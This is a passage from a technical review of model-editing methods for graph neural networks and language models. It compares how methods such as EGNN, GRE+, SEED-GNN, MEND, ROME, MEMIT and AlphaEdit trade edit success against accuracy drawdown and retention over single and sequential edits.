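Fine-tuning on A, the node being corrected, adds a multiple c of A's input to the weights. Without message passing, the two nodes' inputs are perpendicular, so B's score stays the same. With message passing, A's score changes by 1.25c and B's by c, which is 80 percent as much.

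Something similar probably happens in real graphs. Two papers with no words in common have perpendicular features, but the averages over their neighborhoods are likely to share many words. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications*, make this argument for a one-layer GCN. (Their formal theorem adds little, because it assumes that the GCN's outputs are more sensitive to weight changes, which is nearly the conclusion.)

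The edit changes weights that every node uses, so it can also affect a node that has no path to the edited one. The description of the edit as propagating through the graph is therefore slightly misleading.

### What one edit costs

Liu and colleagues made 50 independent edits to each of several networks. For each edit, they picked a misclassified node that the network had not seen in training and fine-tuned all the weights on it until the label was right. Average test accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

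| Graph | GCN | GraphSAGE | Plain network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 89.4 → 84.4 | 86.6 → 82.1 | 71.8 → 68.3 |
| Flickr | 51.2 → 13.9 | 49.0 → 17.2 | 46.8 → 36.7 |
| Reddit | 95.5 → 75.2 | 96.6 → 55.9 | 72.4 → 69.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.2 → 23.7 | 68.4 → 19.1 | 52.7 → 45.2 |

On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, one fix lowered the GCN's accuracy by 46.5 points and the plain network's by 7.5. On Cora, the drops were only 5.0 and 3.5 points. After an edit, the plain network was the most accurate of the three on both Flickr and ogbn-arxiv, although it had been the least accurate before.

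Drawdown varies widely around these averages. On A-computers, a graph of Amazon products, the GCN's drawdown averaged 43.1 points with a standard deviation of 22.3. Liu and colleagues do not report searching for a smaller step size, so more careful fine-tuning might reduce accuracy less than these figures suggest.

Zhong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *GNNs Also Deserve Editing, and They Need It More Than Once*, measured where the damage falls. They fine-tuned a GCN on one misclassified node and compared accuracy before and after at different distances from it:

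| Graph | One link away | Two links away | Three links away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 73.4 → 54.8 | 77.9 → 64.6 | 80.3 → 72.9 |
| Coauthor-CS | 85.2 → 47.8 | 91.7 → 61.9 | 92.2 → 72.9 |
| A-photo | 73.2 → 27.6 | 80.9 → 27.0 | 82.7 → 27.8 |
| A-computers | 54.4 → 31.3 | 71.9 → 19.9 | 79.7 → 21.2 |

On Cora and on Coauthor-CS, which links researchers who have published together, the accuracy loss shrinks with distance from the edited node. On the two Amazon graphs, it is larger three links away than one link away. These graphs have more than 30 links per node, compared with about 4 in Cora, so much of the graph is probably within three links of the edited node. Checking only that node's neighbors could therefore miss most of the damage. The number of links doesn't fully explain the loss, though. Reddit has about 200 per node, yet the GCN lost less than half as much accuracy there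 as on ogbn-arxiv, which has about 14.

Nearly all these edits succeeded. Liu and colleagues, and later Jiang and colleagues, say that edits to transformers, by contrast, succeed less than half the time. The earlier single-edit results on language models contradict that claim, both for MEND and, on most of the models, for plain fine-tuning. The image classifiers in the CIFAR-10 tests were also as easy to correct as the graph networks.

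Editable Training did even worse than fine-tuning in the tests by Liu and colleagues. It lost 52 points on Cora with a GCN, but the preparation had cut accuracy from 89.4 to 32.0 percent before any edit. Poor tuning is a likely cause. When Zhong and colleagues used the same method on Cora, the GCN lost only 1.2 points after its first edit, although they also found large losses on bigger graphs.

### EGNN: editing a network that doesn't see the links

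Since the plain network suffers less from an edit, Liu and colleagues attach one to the graph network and edit only that. Their method, EGNN, works as follows:

1. Run the trained graph network once and store its class scores *h* for every node. Its weights stay frozen from then on.
2. Add a small network *g* that sees only a node's own features *x*. The combined model's scores are *h* + *g*(*x*).
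3. Train *g* briefly on the training nodes to lower −log p(right label) + α × KL divergence between the outputs with and without *g*.
4. To correct a node, fine-tune *g* on it with the loss −log p(desired label), and stop when the label is right.

The KL term in step 3, weighted by α, keeps the new network from changing many predictions before the first edit. The edit itself has no KL term and protects other nodes only because *g* doesn't mix their features. In the small example above, correcting A would therefore leave B's score unchanged.

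With a GCN, EGNN reduced the average drawdown from 46.5 to 2.7 points on ogbn-arxiv and from 65.1 to 2.4 on A-photo, but the drawdown on Flickr was still 6.3 points. Every edit succeeded on the datasets other than A-computers, where EGNN corrected 49 of the 50 nodes with a GCN and 47 with GraphSAGE.

These drawdowns leave out the change in accuracy from adding the small network. On A-computers, EGNN's final accuracy plus its drawdown gives a starting accuracy of 85.2 percent for the GCN, compared with 87.9 percent for the original network. For GraphSAGE, the same sum is about 4 points higher than the original network's accuracy. An owner should compare the edited model with the original network, since that is the one users had before.

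To test whether an edit generalizes, Liu and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10 percent of the training nodes in one class, trained a network with those labels, and then corrected its prediction for one of these nodes. Accuracy on the class rose considerably. But an edit that made the network more likely to predict this class for every node would also raise that accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of generalization unless accuracy on the other classes stays about the same.

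EGNN also needs less time and memory than fine-tuning because editing never repeats message passing. On ogbn-arxiv with GraphSAGE, an edit took 0.17 seconds instead of 0.67 and used about a quarter of the memory.

### Removing the part of the edit that raises the training loss

Jiang and colleagues keep the whole graph network editable and change the gradient instead. Their method is gradient rewiring, or GRE. Let g_target be the gradient of the loss on the node to correct, and g_train the gradient of the average loss on the training nodes. If the editor subtracts η*g* from the weights, the training loss changes by about −η(g_train · *g*), by the first-order formula. It does not rise, to first order, as long as g_train · *g* is at least zero. GRE therefore looks for the closest direction to g_target that meets this condition:

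minimize ½‖*g* − g_target‖² + (λ/2)‖*g*‖², subject to g_train · *g* ≥ 0

The λ term keeps the step short, which limits how much the predictions on training nodes can change. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier v ≥ 0 to the condition and set the derivative with respect to *g* to zero:

*g* = (g_target + v g_train) / (1 + λ)

If g_target · g_train is already zero or positive, then v = 0 and the editor takes an ordinary step, apart from the scaling. If it is negative, v has to be just large enough to make g_train · *g* zero, which gives

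v = −(g_target · g_train) / ‖g_train‖²

For example, if g_target = (1, −2), g_train = (1, 1) and λ = 0, the inner product of the two gradients is −1, so an ordinary step would raise the training loss. The squared length of g_train is 2, so v = 0.5 and *g* = (1.5, −1.5), which is perpendicular to g_train. The step still corrects the node, because *g* · g_target is 4.5, compared with 5 for the ordinary gradient.

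(The closed formula in the paper subtracts v g_train instead of adding it. In this example that would give (0.5, −2.5) and double the conflict. The paper's own derivation leads to the plus sign.)

In the formula, λ changes only the length of the step, so it should have almost no effect with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales gradients. Jiang and colleagues indeed found that drawdown hardly depended on λ on most graphs.

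GRE's first-order condition ignores second-order terms in the training loss. Because training has already pushed g_train close to zero, these terms can raise the loss even when a step is perpendicular to g_train. GRE also computes g_train only once, before the edit, so it goes out of date as the weights move.

The average loss over all training nodes can stay level while the loss on some groups rises. GRE+ therefore splits the training nodes into a few groups (at most five in the tests) and requires that, to first order, the edit not raise the loss on any group. Each group has its own multiplier, and a standard solver computes the multipliers.

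### How much gradient rewiring helps

The average drawdown for single edits to a GCN, in points, was:

| Graph | Fine-tuning | GRE+ | EGNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Coauthor-CS | 3.3 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| A-computers | 43.1 | 40.3 | 2.3 |
| A-photo | 65.1 | 43.9 | 2.4 |
| Flickr | 37.3 | 28.1 | 6.3 |
| Reddit | 20.3 | 15.4 | 1.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 46.5 | 35.9 | 2.7 |

The EGNN column comes from Liu and colleagues and the GRE+ column from Jiang and colleagues. On A-photo, GRE+ cut the GCN's drawdown by about a third, but the GCN still loses 43.9 points of accuracy after one correction, which is too much for the model to be useful. GRE+ beats EGNN only on Cora.

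The GRE+ figures above for Reddit and ogbn-arxiv are swapped relative to the paper, where the two columns are evidently switched. In the paper, accuracy after the edit plus drawdown comes to 70 percent for Reddit and 96 percent for ogbn-arxiv, but the unedited GCN scores about 96 percent on Reddit and 70 percent on ogbn-arxiv. For most graphs, the fine-tuning results also match, to two decimals, those Liu and colleagues had already published. Jiang and colleagues probably copied them, in which case the two methods may have corrected different nodes.

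When Jiang and colleagues plotted success against drawdown, GRE+ had better curves than GRE. Success stayed high at most settings, so the curves differ mainly in drawdown. An exception is GraphSAGE on Flickr, where GRE+ reduced drawdown from 31.9 to 10.6 points but success fell from 100 to 82 percent, so some of the reduction may come from edits that failed.

On the plain network, GRE+ raised the drawdown on four of seven graphs, for example from 6.8 to 18.7 points on A-computers. The paper's own table therefore contradicts its claim that GRE+ consistently improves on ordinary gradient descent.

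GRE+ can also edit EGNN's small network. When Jiang and colleagues reran EGNN with ordinary gradient steps on A-photo with a GCN, it corrected only 77 percent of the chosen nodes, with a drawdown of 0.8 points. With GRE+, all the edits succeeded and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The higher success rate is odd because GRE+ restricts the gradient. Better tuning may be part of the reason, since Jiang and colleagues could choose from up to 20 combinations of settings for GRE+.

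Correcting several nodes in one update was harder. On A-photo with a GCN, GRE+ fixed only half of the nodes in a batch edit and still lowered accuracy by 36.1 points.

### Fifty corrections in a row

The single-edit results do not hold when a model is edited several times in sequence. On A-photo with a GCN, GRE+'s drawdown rose from 43.9 points after one edit to about 65 in a sequence, no better than GRE's. On ogbn-arxiv with GraphSAGE, EGNN's drawdown rose from 0.6 points to as much as 20.

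Zhong and colleagues made 50 corrections one after another and checked all the earlier ones after each edit. They skipped any node that an earlier edit had already put right. These are the results for a GCN after the fiftieth edit, with drawdown in points followed by edit retention:

| Graph | Fine-tuning | EGNN | SEED-GNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 37.0, 62% | 13.2, 44% | 2.6, 100% |
| Coauthor-CS | 59.0, 46% | 1.7, 86% | −0.1, 100% |
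| A-computers | 82.2, 28% | 27.2, 38% | 2.7, 100% |
| A-photo | 92.6, 36% | 11.2, 38% | 1.1, 100% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 66.5, 12% | 4.2, 14% | 6.2, 100% |
| ogbn-products | 64.4, 60% | 34.1, 52% | 10.7, 100% |

The last two rows can mislead about EGNN's behavior over time. On ogbn-arxiv, its drawdown peaked at 58.4 points during the edit sequence but ended at 4.2. Measuring accuracy only at the end would miss that the model had been unusable for part of the sequence.

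Zhong and colleagues' editor, SEED-GNN, uses EGNN's design but fine-tunes the small network on a batch of nodes instead of a single node. The batch contains the node being corrected, 25 training nodes near it, all previously corrected nodes and 75 random training nodes. Fine-tuning stops when all the corrections hold or after 500 steps.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the accuracy drawdown is caused mainly by overfitting to the edited node, and less by message passing. They fine-tuned all the weights of a GCN on A-computers, with and without 100 random training nodes in each batch. After 50 edits, the drawdown was 82.2 points without the extra nodes and 4.3 points with them, although message passing was the same in both runs.

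That comparison omits edit success. With training nodes added to EGNN's edits on the same graph, the drawdown stayed at exactly −0.6 points from the tenth edit to the fiftieth, but only 26 percent of the corrections held at the end, so most of the later edits had apparently done nothing.

A test on ogbn-products is more convincing. Fine-tuning a whole GCN with the full SEED-GNN batch kept all 50 corrections and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, while ordinary fine-tuning kept 60 percent of them and lowered accuracy by 64.4 points. So an editor can change the message-passing layers without ruining the model. (On the other five graphs, the paper prints identical results for GCN and GraphSAGE in this test, so at least one of each pair must be wrong.) The plain network's smaller accuracy losses still suggest that message passing makes overfitting more harmful. The two explanations are compatible,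 and adding training nodes addresses both.

SEED-GNN's advantage over EGNN is partly due to a smaller learning rate, 0.001 instead of 0.01. At 0.01, SEED-GNN's average drawdown over the sequence on ogbn-arxiv with a GCN was 10.0 points, not much better than EGNN's 13.0. Retention was near 100 percent at either rate, so the larger batch explains that result. The evidence for including nearby training nodes in the batch is mixed. On Cora, batches with only random training nodes had about the same drawdown as batches with both random and nearby nodes, and batches with only nearby nodes did worse. On ogbn-arxiv, however, leaving out the nearby nodes made most edits fail.

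SEED-GNN is a risky choice for correcting a single node. The first edit failed in 6 of the 25 combinations of graph and network that Zhong and colleagues tested. The other nodes in the batch work against the correction, and the editor can reach its step limit before the edit succeeds.

Three of those failures were on YelpChi, a graph of restaurant and hotel reviews, 14.5 percent of them fraudulent. After 50 edits, a GCN trained on this graph had lost 93.3 points of accuracy with EGNN and 7.2 with SEED-GNN. (The starting accuracies printed with these results match Cora's and must be wrong, because one drawdown is larger than its starting accuracy.) Even the smaller loss could be serious. A model that labeled every review honest would be right about 85 percent of the time, so the owner can't tell from accuracy alone whether the edited model still catches fraud.

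### Repairing many nodes with the network frozen

More recent work adjusts only how the graph network combines its final messages. In many of these networks, a node's class scores are a weighted sum of contributions from its neighbors. In *Local Evidence and Geometric Readout Repair in Trained GNNs*, Tomeh and Attali (2026) ask whether different weights would have given the correct class.

Suppose one neighbor puts the right class 1 point ahead of its rival and another puts it 3 points behind. The right class loses by 1 point if the weights are 0.5 each, but wins by 0.2 if they are 0.8 and 0.2. If both neighbors put it behind, no choice of weights would correct the prediction. For each node, Tomeh and Attali solve a linear program that maximizes the right class's lead while keeping the total weight fixed.

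Across eight graphs and eight kinds of network, reweighting could fix 59.2 percent of the errors, and each fix required reweighting about two contributions on average. The share of errors it could fix ranged from 29.5 percent on Citeseer, a citation graph, to 73.1 percent on Chameleon.

The linear program requires the right label, so Tomeh and Attali use it only for diagnosis. But an owner who wants to correct a chosen node already knows its label. New weights for that node's final sum would leave every other node's prediction unchanged, so the drawdown would be practically zero. The fix would also not generalize to other nodes.

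Two add-on networks, trained on the training nodes, correct nodes whose labels are unknown. One selects new weights, and the other adds a correction directly to a node's class scores. Mean accuracy rose from 62.6 percent to 63.8 with new weights and to 65.3 with direct corrections. A version of the direct method that doesn't use the neighbors' messages reached 64.6, so most of the gain doesn't depend on them. Direct corrections added 13.4 points on a graph called Roman-empire and almost nothing on the citation graphs.

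*Propagate, Then Sharpen* (2026) needs even less access. It refines a frozen classifier's predictions using only the output probabilities and the graph's links, for cases where node features are missing or corrupted and the owner can't retrain. It alternates between spreading the probabilities along the links and concentrating each node's probability on its most likely classes.

Both methods aim to raise overall accuracy, and neither lets the user specify a node to correct and its desired label. An owner who wants to correct a particular node would have to check whether the repair fixed it and count the predictions it broke. Tomeh and Attali do not report that count.

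## What happens when edits are applied one after another

Most of the image and text results so far come from independent edits, where each edit is undone before the next is made. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) describes this as the default way to test an editor. But the owner of a deployed model keeps each correction when making the next, and results can be much worse over a sequence, as they were for the graph networks edited fifty times in a row.

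### The same three mistakes, edited three ways

In this example, a linear classifier has weights (−1, −1, 3) and answers "yes" when the score is positive. It gets inputs A, B and C wrong and a held-out input H right. To correct an input, the editor adds a positive or negative multiple of it to the weights, so that its score becomes 1 if the right answer is "yes" or −1 if it is "no".

An editor can correct three wrong predictions, A, B and C, in three ways. With independent edits, it makes each correction from the original weights. In a batch edit, it computes the same three changes separately and adds them all at once, as MEND does. In a sequence, it corrects A, then B, then C, starting each correction after the first from the weights left by the previous one.

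| Input | Right answer | Score before | After independent edits | After the batch edit | After the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = (1, 0, 0) | yes | −1 | 1 (edit to A) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| B = (0, 1, 0) | yes | −1 | 1 (edit to B) | 1 | 1 |
| C = (1, 0, 1) | no | 2 | −1 (edit to C) | 1 | −1 |
| H = (0, 1, −1) | no | −4 | −4, −2 and −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The independent edits all succeed and cause no drawdown. The batch edit corrects only B, because the changes for A and C partly cancel. In the sequence, every edit works when the editor makes it, but the edit to C undoes the edit to A, and the prediction for H ends up wrong. The edit to C is also larger than the independent one. Correcting A raised C's score from 2 to 4, so the editor has to subtract 2.5 times C instead of 1.5 times C.

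The perfect average is taken over three different models, each with one correction. No choice of three weights gets all four inputs right, so no single model can achieve what the average seems to imply. A large network can hold more corrections, but an average over independent edits doesn't show whether one model can hold them all at once.

The average drawdown can also obscure rare edits that destroy a model's accuracy. Suppose one edit in 500 reduces accuracy from 70 percent to zero. Such edits add only 0.14 points to the average drawdown of independent edits, but a sequence of 1,000 edits has about an 86 percent chance of including at least one.

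A sequence of edits can fail because new edits stop working, the model loses old edits, or its accuracy or general ability declines. Success rate, edit retention and drawdown measure these failures separately, but one failure can cause another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) points out that once a model has lost its basic language ability, later edits also fail.

### Batch edits with MEND

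Mitchell and colleagues corrected up to 125 answers at once in BART-base, after training MEND and Editable Training for each batch size:

| Edits in the batch | MEND success | MEND drawdown (points) | Editable Training success | Editable Training drawdown (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 0.2 | 99% | <0.1 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.5 | 94% | 0.7 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 75 | 78% | 1.1 | 16% | 0.5 |
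| 125 | 67% | 1.2 | 11% | 0.6 |

(For 25 edits, the paper's text gives MEND 96 percent success and less than 1 point of drawdown. The table's figures fit the trend better.)

MEND's drawdown for 125 edits is only six times its drawdown for one, so falling edit success limits the batch size here. Much of that decline probably occurs because MEND computes each change without accounting for the others and then adds them together. Editable Training has less drawdown in large batches but makes few of the requested corrections.

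Edits may cause damage that question-answering accuracy doesn't measure. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) made batch edits with MEND and MEMIT and tested the models on eight other tasks, including summarization and arithmetic. In most cases, scores fell as the batch grew.

### About 60 and 140 corrections in a row

Huang and colleagues compared eight editors on sequences of real mistakes. They split the editing data into 20 parts and corrected each part's mistakes as they appeared. The base models made about 63 mistakes per part in fact-checking and 139 in question answering. The results below are averages over the 20 parts. The last two columns give the final model's accuracy on training examples and on test data, as a share of the base model's.

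For fact-checking:

| Editor | Success rate | Rephrasings corrected | Edit retention | Training accuracy kept | Test accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100% | 61% | 59% | 89.3% | 94.6% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 74% | 83% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| Last layer, KL penalty | 100% | 53% | 45% | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| All layers, KL penalty | 100% | 71% | 49% | 99.8% | 101.1% |
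| MEND | 4% | 3% | 6% | 34.9% | 65.2% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 14% | 12% | 28% | 48.6% | 65.0% |
| SERA | 100% | 89% | 100% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| Transformer-Patcher | 100% | 82% | 100% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

For question answering:

| Editor | Success rate | Rephrasings corrected | Edit retention | Training accuracy kept | Test accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100% | 58% | 30% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
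| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 68% | 43% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Last layer, KL penalty | 100% | 57% | 28% | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| All layers, KL penalty | 100% | 68% | 39% | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| MEND | 41% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 9% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SERA | 100% | 90% | 98% | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer-Patcher | 99.9% | 82% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

SERA is a simplified SERAC that returns the stored answer instead of running a second model.

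Fine-tuning corrected every mistake, but later edits undid some of the corrections. When fine-tuning changed all the layers, the final question-answering model retained only 43 percent of them. Adding the KL penalty protected test accuracy slightly better but reduced retention, from 83 to 49 percent in fact-checking. The penalty limits changes to the model's predictions on a sample of other inputs, so it doesn't necessarily protect earlier corrections.

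SERA, by contrast, kept nearly all its edits but lost almost a tenth of the test accuracy, presumably because its gate opened on questions that no edit covered. Patches had the best balance, retaining at least 99 percent of the corrections with almost no loss of accuracy, though they carried over to somewhat fewer rephrasings than SERA's edits did.

MEND and KnowledgeEditor failed in all three ways. The fact-checking model's test accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, and the question-answering model answered nothing correctly. Each wrong prediction triggers an edit, so a collapsed model receives far more than 63 or 139 edits. Most of the failures that gave MEND its 4 percent success rate may therefore have happened after the collapse.

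### Why trained editors fail once the weights have moved

Both trained editors worked for the first few edits of each sequence, then failed. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the growing difference between the edited weights and the weights the hypernetworks trained on.

The earlier two-number example of MEND shows how this can happen. MEND replaced the activations (1, 2) with (0, 2), so that the edit had no effect on another input with activations (2, 0). Suppose an edit to a lower layer has since moved that input's activations to (2, 1). Their inner product with (0, 2) is now 2 instead of 0, so the edit disturbs that input as much as an ordinary gradient step would have originally. This error moves the weights further, and the next edit's error can be larger.

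Retraining the hypernetwork after every edit should avoid the mismatch, but Huang and colleagues found that this took hours each time. Fine-tuning computes a new gradient from the current weights, so it can keep correcting new mistakes even as it undoes earlier corrections.

### Thousands of corrections

Huang and colleagues then ran three of the editors on the whole editing set as a single stream. The base model made 1,231 mistakes on the fact-checking stream and 2,766 on the question-answering stream.

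| Task and editor | Edits made | Rephrasings corrected | Edit retention | Test accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checking, patches | 998 | 82% | 100% | 100.0% |
| Fact-checking, fine-tuning with KL penalty | 1,250 | 54% | 16% | 100.2% |
| Fact-checking, SERA | 1,588 | 89% | 100% | 70.9% |
| Questions, patches | 2,308 | 81% | 97% | 94.8% |
| Questions, fine-tuning with KL penalty | 2,821 | 69% | 14% | 97.4% |
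| Questions, SERA | 3,558 | 90% | 97% | 69.4% |

The fine-tuned fact-checking model kept all its test accuracy while losing 84 percent of its corrections. Tracking test accuracy alone would not have revealed this loss, so every earlier correction needs to be retested regularly.

On question answering, the patched model kept 94.8 percent of its test accuracy, losing about 1.2 percentage points from a base of 23.1 percent. Fine-tuning lost only about 0.6 points, but the patched model made fewer mistakes on the editing stream. Huang and colleagues suggest that this contrast arose because the stream and the test set differ (the base model scored 47.9 percent on the stream and 23.1 percent on the test set), or because the patches slightly overfit the stream. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between editors may be due to chance.

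SERA needed more edits than the base model had mistakes, presumably because correcting an error caused by its gate stores another edit, which can also open the gate when it shouldn't.

### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

Larger language models show a different pattern. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made long sequences of CounterFact edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J. No two edits had the same subject, so none should have overwritten another. The researchers rechecked earlier edits along the way and tested the models on four language tasks, including judging sentiment.

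With fine-tuning, new edits kept succeeding, but the model retained only a handful of old ones at any time. MEND lost its earlier edits almost immediately. ROME did much better at first. Nearly every edit succeeded and the model lost old ones slowly, although its accuracy on neighboring facts fell steadily. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit depending on the sample, a single update erased most earlier edits and the model's ability to do the four tasks. New edits also began to fail.

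When edits were made one at a time, MEMIT caused models to forget about a third as many facts as ROME did. With MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed only after about 1,400 edits, and its scores on the four tasks held up until then. GPT2-XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed, so the score on a single task is a poor indicator of when a model will collapse.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli blame the growing distance between the edited layer and its original weights, which eventually leaves the other layers unable to use its output. Gu, Xu and colleagues measured this drift for ROME on GPT-2 XL. After 15 edits, the summed size of the weight changes was seven times what it was after one, and the share of weights that had changed by more than 17.1 percent had risen from 10 to 52 percent. But the single-edit results showed that distance only roughly predicts damage.

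### A coding mistake behind ROME's collapse

ROME's sudden collapse was caused by "disabling edits", edits to certain facts that broke the model even when applied first to a fresh copy. They moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced them to a mistake in the published code.

ROME's formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, where k is the key for the edited fact and C holds the statistics of ordinary keys. This number is always positive. ROME averages k over several prompts that put random text before the question, to help the edit carry over to other contexts. The code used this average in some places and the key of the plain prompt, k°, in others, so it divided by kᵀC⁻¹k°, which can be close to zero.

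In the earlier two-dimensional case, C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. If both keys are (1, 1), the editor divides by 1/9 + 1 = 10/9. If the plain key is (1, −0.1) instead, it divides by 1/9 − 1/10 = 1/90, and the same correction to the value requires a weight change 100 times as large.

Using the averaged key throughout removed the disabling edits. The table compares the original and corrected code on the same 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

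| Code and type of edit | Edit examples | Rephrasings | Neighboring facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, independent | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Corrected, independent | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Original, sequential | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Corrected, sequential | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

On the edit examples, the two versions score almost the same in independent tests, but after a sequence of edits they differ by more than 35 points. These scores only reflect which of two answers is more probable, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score around 50 percent. Against that baseline, the corrected code still seriously damages neighboring facts. The paper describes large-scale editing "without loss of performance", but reports in its limitations section that performance on other tasks still declines.

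MEMIT's collapse needs a different explanation. The changes accumulated from earlier edits must have contributed, because the edit that triggered the collapse did no harm when it was applied first.

### How many edits general abilities survive

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked models' scores on general benchmarks over sequences of up to 1,000 edits in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* These are their MMLU scores, in percent. A dash means no result was reported for that number of edits. PMET is an editing method related to MEMIT.

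| Model and editor | No edits | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B, ROME | 45.9 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Llama2-7B, MEMIT | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7B, PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama2-7B, MEND | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 62.3 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0 | – | – |
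| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 62.3 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, PMET | 62.3 | 62.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing would score 25 percent, so Llama2-7B had lost nearly everything that MMLU measures after 50 ROME edits. A score of zero means that the model no longer produces usable answers. Asked an arithmetic question whose answer is 366, Llama2-7B wrote a fluent but wrong solution ending in 9 after 50 ROME edits, and after 100 it just repeated "4." (If these tests used ROME's original code, the coding mistake may account for some of this.)

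One model withstood 1,000 PMET edits and the other fewer than 20, so tests on one model can't establish a safe number of edits for another. Evidence on model size also conflicts. Li, Liu and colleagues found that ROME damaged larger models more slowly, but *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports generally greater damage in larger models.

The MEND row is hard to believe, because *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* found sharp losses after 20 MEND edits and Huang and colleagues saw complete collapse. Li, Liu and colleagues measured general ability rather than edit success, so their MEND edits may have barely changed the model. They also report that GRACE reduced every benchmark to zero within 100 edits, although in other studies it left unrelated answers almost unchanged. Neither the MEND result nor the GRACE result is a safe basis for choosing an editor.

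### What newer work has confirmed and overturned

Collapse also happens in newer models. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, tested sequences of 3,000 edits on Gemma2, Qwen3 and Llama3.1. The existing editors they compared got steadily worse and eventually collapsed, though the paper was proposing a competing editor. Yang and colleagues, whose realistic scoring put average success at 9.3 percent after 1,000 edits, also found MEND unusable for sequential edits at every batch size, and they give the same explanation as Huang and colleagues.

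Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly models lose earlier edits in *ForgetBench*. They made 500 edits in a row and retested all earlier edits after every ten. An editor's half-life is the number of later edits after which accuracy on an old edit falls to half its starting level. For isolated facts, such as an invented person's age, MEMIT's half-life was five or six edits on two models. On two others, none of its edits succeeded, so there was no half-life to measure.

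AlphaEdit's half-life ranged from 39 edits on Llama-3-8B to more than 500 on a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model. On the DeepSeek model, AlphaEdit retained 97.9 percent of old edits, but accuracy was 93 points lower on rephrased questions. Retention tests should therefore include rephrasings, since the model kept the edited answers almost only for the exact wording used in each edit.

Forgetting earlier edits does not appear to be inherent to fine-tuning, contrary to previous belief. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* found that earlier tests had trained the model on one edit at a time until it learned that edit, without returning to it. After 1,000 edits in this order, Llama-3-8B retained 51 percent of the first fifth of the edits and 96 percent of the last fifth. When the same method cycled through all 1,000 edits repeatedly, the model retained 97 to 99 percent of each fifth. On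 Mistral-7B, this change raised overall success from 41.1 to 100 percent.

But cycling through all the edits turns the sequence into a batch. For corrections that arrive over time, the paper proposes storing them all and fine-tuning on the whole collection whenever there is a new one. The result is compatible with the low retention that Huang and colleagues measured, because their fine-tuning didn't revisit old edits. Cycling also didn't reliably protect general abilities. With one edit per step, Mistral-7B's average score on general tests fell from 18.1 to 15.6 percent. Averaging the gradients of several edits per step preserved these abilities much better.

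*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that early edits can help later ones succeed if the editor normalizes its updates using running statistics, and that removing this step causes immediate collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links collapse to the disruption of a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, and an editor can be built to protect those directions.

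## Methods built for hundreds or thousands of successive edits

Several newer editors still work after sequences of edits that ruin a model edited with ROME or MEMIT. Nearly all the evidence comes from editing short factual statements in language models. Most tests apply the edits in groups of 100, so a sequence of 2,000 edits changes the weights only 20 times. Correcting each mistake as it appears would change them 2,000 times, and some of these editors fail when used that way.

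### AlphaEdit: using only the free directions

MEMIT uses a penalty to keep the average disturbance to existing keys small, but small disturbances add up over many edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this penalty with a strict condition, Δk = 0 for every protected key k, where Δ is the weight change. The layer's output for those keys therefore doesn't change. The protected keys come from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. AlphaEdit finds the directions these keys don't use, called their null space, and builds a matrix P that removes all other components from a weight change. P doesn't depend on the edits, so AlphaEdit computes it only once.

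Earlier edits get a penalty instead of a condition. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new edits, R what the layer's outputs for them still lack, and Kₚ the keys of all earlier edits. AlphaEdit minimizes

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The first term measures how far the new edits fall short, the second measures how much they disturb earlier edits, and the third measures the size of the change.

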